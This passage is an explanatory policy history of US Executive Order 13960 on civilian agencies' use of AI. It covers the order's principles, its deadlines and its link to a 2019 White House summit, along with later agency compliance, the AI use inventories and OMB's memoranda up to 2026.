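The summit probably had some influence on Executive Order 13960, but no public document shows how much. The order, which Trump signed in December 2020, set principles for civilian agencies' use of AI and required them to list their uses. Several officials behind the summit were still at OSTP, and the order deals with some of the same subjects. However, most of its contents more likely came from another source.

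### From September 2019 to December 2020

GSA launched its AI Center of Excellence in September 2019, at most three weeks after the summit, so it must have planned the center beforehand. The center was meant to help agencies with methods such as computer vision and robotic process automation (software that repeats routine office steps). An AI Community of Practice followed soon after, according to the White House's archived AI page.

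OSTP released its annual report on the American AI Initiative on 26 February 2020 (Federal Laboratory Consortium, *White House Releases American AI Initiative*, 2020). In the report, OSTP described the summit and, two pages later, promised a "governance approach" to the government's own AI. This promise seems to be the earliest public sign of what became Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed on 3 December 2020.

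The AI in Government Act of 2020 became law on 27 December. It gave GSA's AI centre a legal basis for five years. It also gave OMB 270 days to issue a memorandum on agencies' use and purchase of AI. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had 18 months to create or update an official job category for AI work and to forecast how many AI staff each agency would need.

### What the order requires

The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) applies to AI that agencies design, develop, buy or use to carry out their missions, improve decisions or provide a specific public benefit. It covers existing systems as well as new ones, including those that contractors build for an agency. Trump left out:

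- the Defense Department and bodies wholly within the intelligence community;
- independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Reserve Board;
- AI in defence or national security systems at any agency;
- AI inside common commercial products, such as word processors and map navigation;
- AI research and development, although the principles should inform research aimed at later government use.

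The JAIC was therefore outside the order from the start.

Agencies within its scope must follow nine principles. Their AI must be:

1. lawful and respectful of national values, including privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
2. purposeful, with benefits that significantly outweigh risks the agency can assess and manage;
3. accurate, reliable and effective, and suited to the task for which its developers trained it;
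4. safe, secure and resilient, including against deliberate manipulation;
5. understandable to experts, users and others, as appropriate;
6. responsible and traceable, with clear human roles and good records;
7. regularly monitored, with a way to switch off a system that misbehaves;
8. transparent to Congress and the public, as far as practicable;
9. accountable, with safeguards that the agency enforces and audits, and training for its staff.

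The principles are broad, and phrases such as "as appropriate" leave much to an agency's judgement. None of them mentions bias, although the first covers civil rights. Congress, by contrast, told OMB in the AI in Government Act to identify good ways to find and reduce discriminatory bias.

Trump's order left the details to OMB, which had to publish a roadmap of the policies it would write or revise, with a schedule for consulting the public where appropriate. Each agency had to draw up an annual inventory of its current and planned AI use cases, except classified or sensitive ones. It then had to check its existing systems against the order and fix or retire any that fell short.

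The order sets most deadlines as a number of days. The dates below are the latest possible, assuming each body took all the time allowed for the previous step.

| Deadline | Responsible body | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2021 | Each agency | Name an official to coordinate work on the principles |
| 17 January 2021 | Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council | List interagency groups that agencies could join |
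| 17 January 2021 | OPM | List the government's staff rotation programmes and work out how they could add AI expertise |
| 1 February 2021 | CIO Council | Publish the format for inventories |
| 3 March 2021 | GSA | Start an AI track in the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which places outside experts in agencies |
| 1 June 2021 | OMB | Publish the policy roadmap |
| 16 July 2021 | OPM | Recommend how to use the rotation programmes |
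| 31 July 2021, then yearly | Each agency | Complete its inventory |
| 29 September 2021 | Each agency | Share the inventory with other agencies |
| 28 November 2021 | Each agency | Publish the inventory and approve plans to fix or retire AI that breaches the order |

Only the first three deadlines fell before Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, so Trump left nearly all the difficult work to the next administration.

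### An example: a regulation-search tool

The order would apply to a civilian agency's use of a tool like the HHS pilot, which looks for outdated regulations, because the tool supports decisions about the agency's rules. The agency would have to include the tool in the inventory even if it were only planning to use it.

Under the principles, the agency shouldn't rely on the tool to judge which rules cost too much if the developers trained it to spot dead citations. Reviewers would need to understand why the tool flagged a provision, and the agency should record what the tool flagged and who made the final decision. To monitor the tool, the agency could track how many flagged provisions its experts confirm.

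If the agency found that the tool often misread rules, it would have 120 days from completing the inventory to approve a plan to repair or retire the tool. The agency would then have to "strive" to carry out the plan within another 180 days, "subject to existing resource levels".

The agency could use the tool without outside approval, and it could meet the publication requirement while keeping its method unpublished, as HHS had. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a company or patient group harmed by a bad repeal could not sue for a breach of the order itself, but it could still challenge the repeal under ordinary administrative law.

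### The case for the summit's influence

Kratsios and Lynne Parker, who had led the agency panel, signed the annual report's opening letter. They and Droegemeier were still at OSTP when Trump signed the order. The link with OMB was weaker because Kent had left government that July.

The order also covers subjects discussed at the summit. OSTP had wanted to build a federal AI workforce and partner with outsiders, and the fellowship track does a little of both. The inventories would help agencies share good practice. But any policy on government AI would be likely to cover these subjects, so the overlap is weak evidence that the summit shaped the order.

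The wording of the order is better evidence. Like OSTP's annual report, it says that some agencies are "already leading the way" and gives the same three examples: processing grant applications, checking solicitations and predictive maintenance. It also calls for "due respect for our Nation's values", a phrase OSTP had used when promising its governance approach. Whoever drafted the order almost certainly had the annual report to hand.

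This connects the order to the report, but only indirectly to the summit. OSTP did not say that it had learned of those three uses at the summit. The order's first example, using AI to speed up regulatory reform, matches the HHS presentation. But by December 2020 HHS had published its clean-up rule and GSA had announced its regulatory-review contract, so the drafters could have learned of this use in other ways.

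### The case against

Neither the order nor the accompanying White House article, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government*, mentions the summit. On its own, this is weak evidence against the summit's influence, because executive orders rarely mention the meetings that preceded them. Executive Order 13859 doesn't mention the 2018 summit either, yet OSTP later wrote that ideas from that meeting had led to discussions that informed the national strategy.

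The White House's archived AI page is stronger evidence against a link between the summit and the order. On it, the White House listed the 2019 summit, GSA's regulatory-review effort, the AI centre, the community of practice and the order. It said that the HHS pilot featured at the summit had led to the GSA effort, but made no such claim about the centre, the community of practice or the order. The White House used the page to showcase the administration's achievements, so it had good reason to mention a link with the order if it knew of one.

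OSTP also had other priorities just after the summit. *White House OSTP Official Lynne Parker on Upcoming AI Memo* (Edwards, 2019) reports that in October 2019 Parker described the next White House memorandum on AI as guidance on overseeing its use "in the private sector". If the summit persuaded OSTP that agencies urgently needed rules for their own AI, OSTP did not show it for a long time.

The order's nine principles more likely came from the sources the White House named. Trump tied the order to Executive Order 13859 and cited the Defense Department's ethical principles of February 2020 and the intelligence community's of July 2020. The White House wrote in the accompanying article that the nine principles built on these. The Defense Department's principles already required AI to be traceable and called for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behaved in unintended ways.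 The order contains both ideas in very similar language.

The OECD's principles of May 2019 also overlap with the order's, although the order doesn't cite them. That same month, four months before the summit, senators introduced a version of the AI in Government Act. Congress was already considering a GSA centre and OMB guidance on agencies' AI, so the administration had a reason to act regardless of what guests said at the summit.

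Most plausibly, the summit was one of several discussions that led to the annual report's promise, and the order fulfilled that promise using principles developed elsewhere. There would probably have been a similar order without the summit.

### How well agencies carried out the order

Compliance was poor at first. Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) found public evidence of implementation for fewer than 40% of 45 requirements in Executive Orders 13859 and 13960 and the AI in Government Act. It also checked transparency requirements at up to 220 agencies and found that nearly half the agencies had not published an inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

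This method can miss work that agencies did not publish. That is a limitation for internal tasks, such as naming an official, but not for the inventories, which agencies were supposed to publish.

In a review published in December 2023, GAO examined 23 large civilian agencies, whose officials its staff could question directly. It compared the agencies' AI inventories with federal guidance and checked whether they had met other AI requirements. Twenty agencies reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but 15 of those agencies had incomplete or inaccurate entries. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB.

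OMB also missed its deadline under the AI in Government Act. Its memorandum was due in September 2021, but OMB did not issue one, M-24-10, until 28 March 2024, two and a half years later.

### From Biden's order to OMB's 2025 memoranda

By then Congress had passed the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, which required agencies to keep and publish inventories for five years. The act also required OMB to consider the principles in Executive Order 13960 when writing its guidance, though OMB did not have to adopt them.

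Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, also required annual inventories, according to the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory*. M-24-10 then set minimum safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) cited Biden's order, the 2022 law and M-24-10 as the authority for the 2024 inventories.

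Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept much of the system built under it. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, issued on 3 April, OMB's director told agencies to use AI to improve services (Vought, 2025). This memorandum, M-25-21, replaced M-24-10. A second one, M-25-22, replaced Biden's guidance on buying AI (Federal Budget IQ, *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*). Agencies kept their chief AI officers and inventories. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) described M-25-21 as similar in content to its predecessor but more flexible, with more left to agencies.

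By then, two of the summit's leading figures were back at OSTP, Kratsios as director and Parker as principal deputy director. Parker publicly promoted the memoranda, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation*. Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy* reported that OSTP had worked closely with OMB on them. This is stronger evidence for the influence of the people who ran the summit on later rules than for the influence of the summit itself.

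#### High-impact AI

The biggest change was in which systems need extra safeguards. Under Biden, the safeguards applied to AI that could "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. They now apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action with serious consequences. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, objected that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis when a person uses its output to decide, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Her objection is strong because an official who approves nearly everything a system recommends still formally makes the decision.

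*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study from the policy institute Brookings, matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those previously in the rights or safety category, 85% kept the equivalent label, but 32 lost it, including nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement. More seriously, over 85% of the high-impact systems in full use lacked some of the risk information OMB required. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place or stop using the systems.

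### What the newest inventories show

The official total for 2025 was 3,611 uses of AI, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that OMB published the total on 14 April 2026 and that 1,818 of the uses were in operation or on trial.

Estimates of the increase differ because the 2024 total changed. In January 2025 the federal chief information officer wrote on the CIO Council's website that agencies had reported over 1,700 uses for 2024. The 2025 total is 105% higher than the 2024 figure of 1,757. But OMB later updated the 2024 list to 2,133 uses, as FedScoop reported, which makes the rise about 69%. The 69% figure is better because it uses the more complete list.

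Even 69% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mainly because the agency changed its reporting to include research projects, it told FedScoop. Without NASA, the rise is about 51%. Brookings also warned that the inventories leave out AI deployed through DOGE. The missing systems could include SweetREX, DOGE's tool for cutting regulations, which is the kind of system the public might most want to see listed.

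Some of the growth is real. At 11 agencies, uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025).

The exemption in Trump's 2020 order for AI in common commercial products suits current software poorly, now that many office programs include a chatbot. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to declare 20 common kinds of use, though they could report all uses of one kind together. The list includes AI in word processors and map applications, the two examples the order gave of what it did not cover. It also includes searching for agency information, so an agency could declare a simple regulation-search tool this way. A tool that recommended rules for repeal would probably need its own entry.

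### Guidance in 2026 and the AI Action Plan

OMB's memoranda left gaps, and other bodies have filled some of them. In August 2026 OPM advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably does not need the extra safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in* (2026). The same month, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explained how to decide which AI inputs, outputs and audit trails count as federal records, which should help agencies follow the order's principle on traceability.

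GSA has also written contract rules for AI, a subject that the record of the summit does not cover. According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), the rules were due to take effect on 19 October 2026 and included changes that industry groups had requested.

Oversight bodies still find weaknesses. GAO (2026) concluded that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that in September the Small Business Administration's inspector general said the agency needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses.

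Kratsios also co-signed the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the second Trump administration's national AI strategy. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations, of which the administration had completed a public step for seven and partly carried out 54 by late August 2026. The plan covers government use, and GSA now gives agencies access to commercial AI through its USAi platform and OneGov agreements. But the plan's priorities, as Kratsios summarised them to Congress in January 2026, were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology, and, as in September 2019, they did not include government use of AI.

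### Which parts of Executive Order 13960 still apply

The order is still in force. OMB's 2025 guidance cited it as one of three authorities for the inventories, along with the 2022 law and M-25-21. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) does the same. The order never covered the Federal Reserve Board, whose *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) cites the AI in Government Act and M-25-21 instead.

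The order's nine principles, the annual inventory and the duty to fix or retire AI that breaches the order still apply to the agencies it covers. In practice, OMB now decides what an inventory must contain, and M-25-21 has more specific safeguards than the order. The deadlines for the one-off tasks given to OMB, GSA and OPM passed long ago.

The order may outlast the laws that followed it. The legal basis for GSA's AI centre expired in December 2025 unless Congress renewed it, and the inventory requirement in the 2022 law ends around the start of 2028. The order's inventory requirement has no end date, though a president could revoke it at any time.
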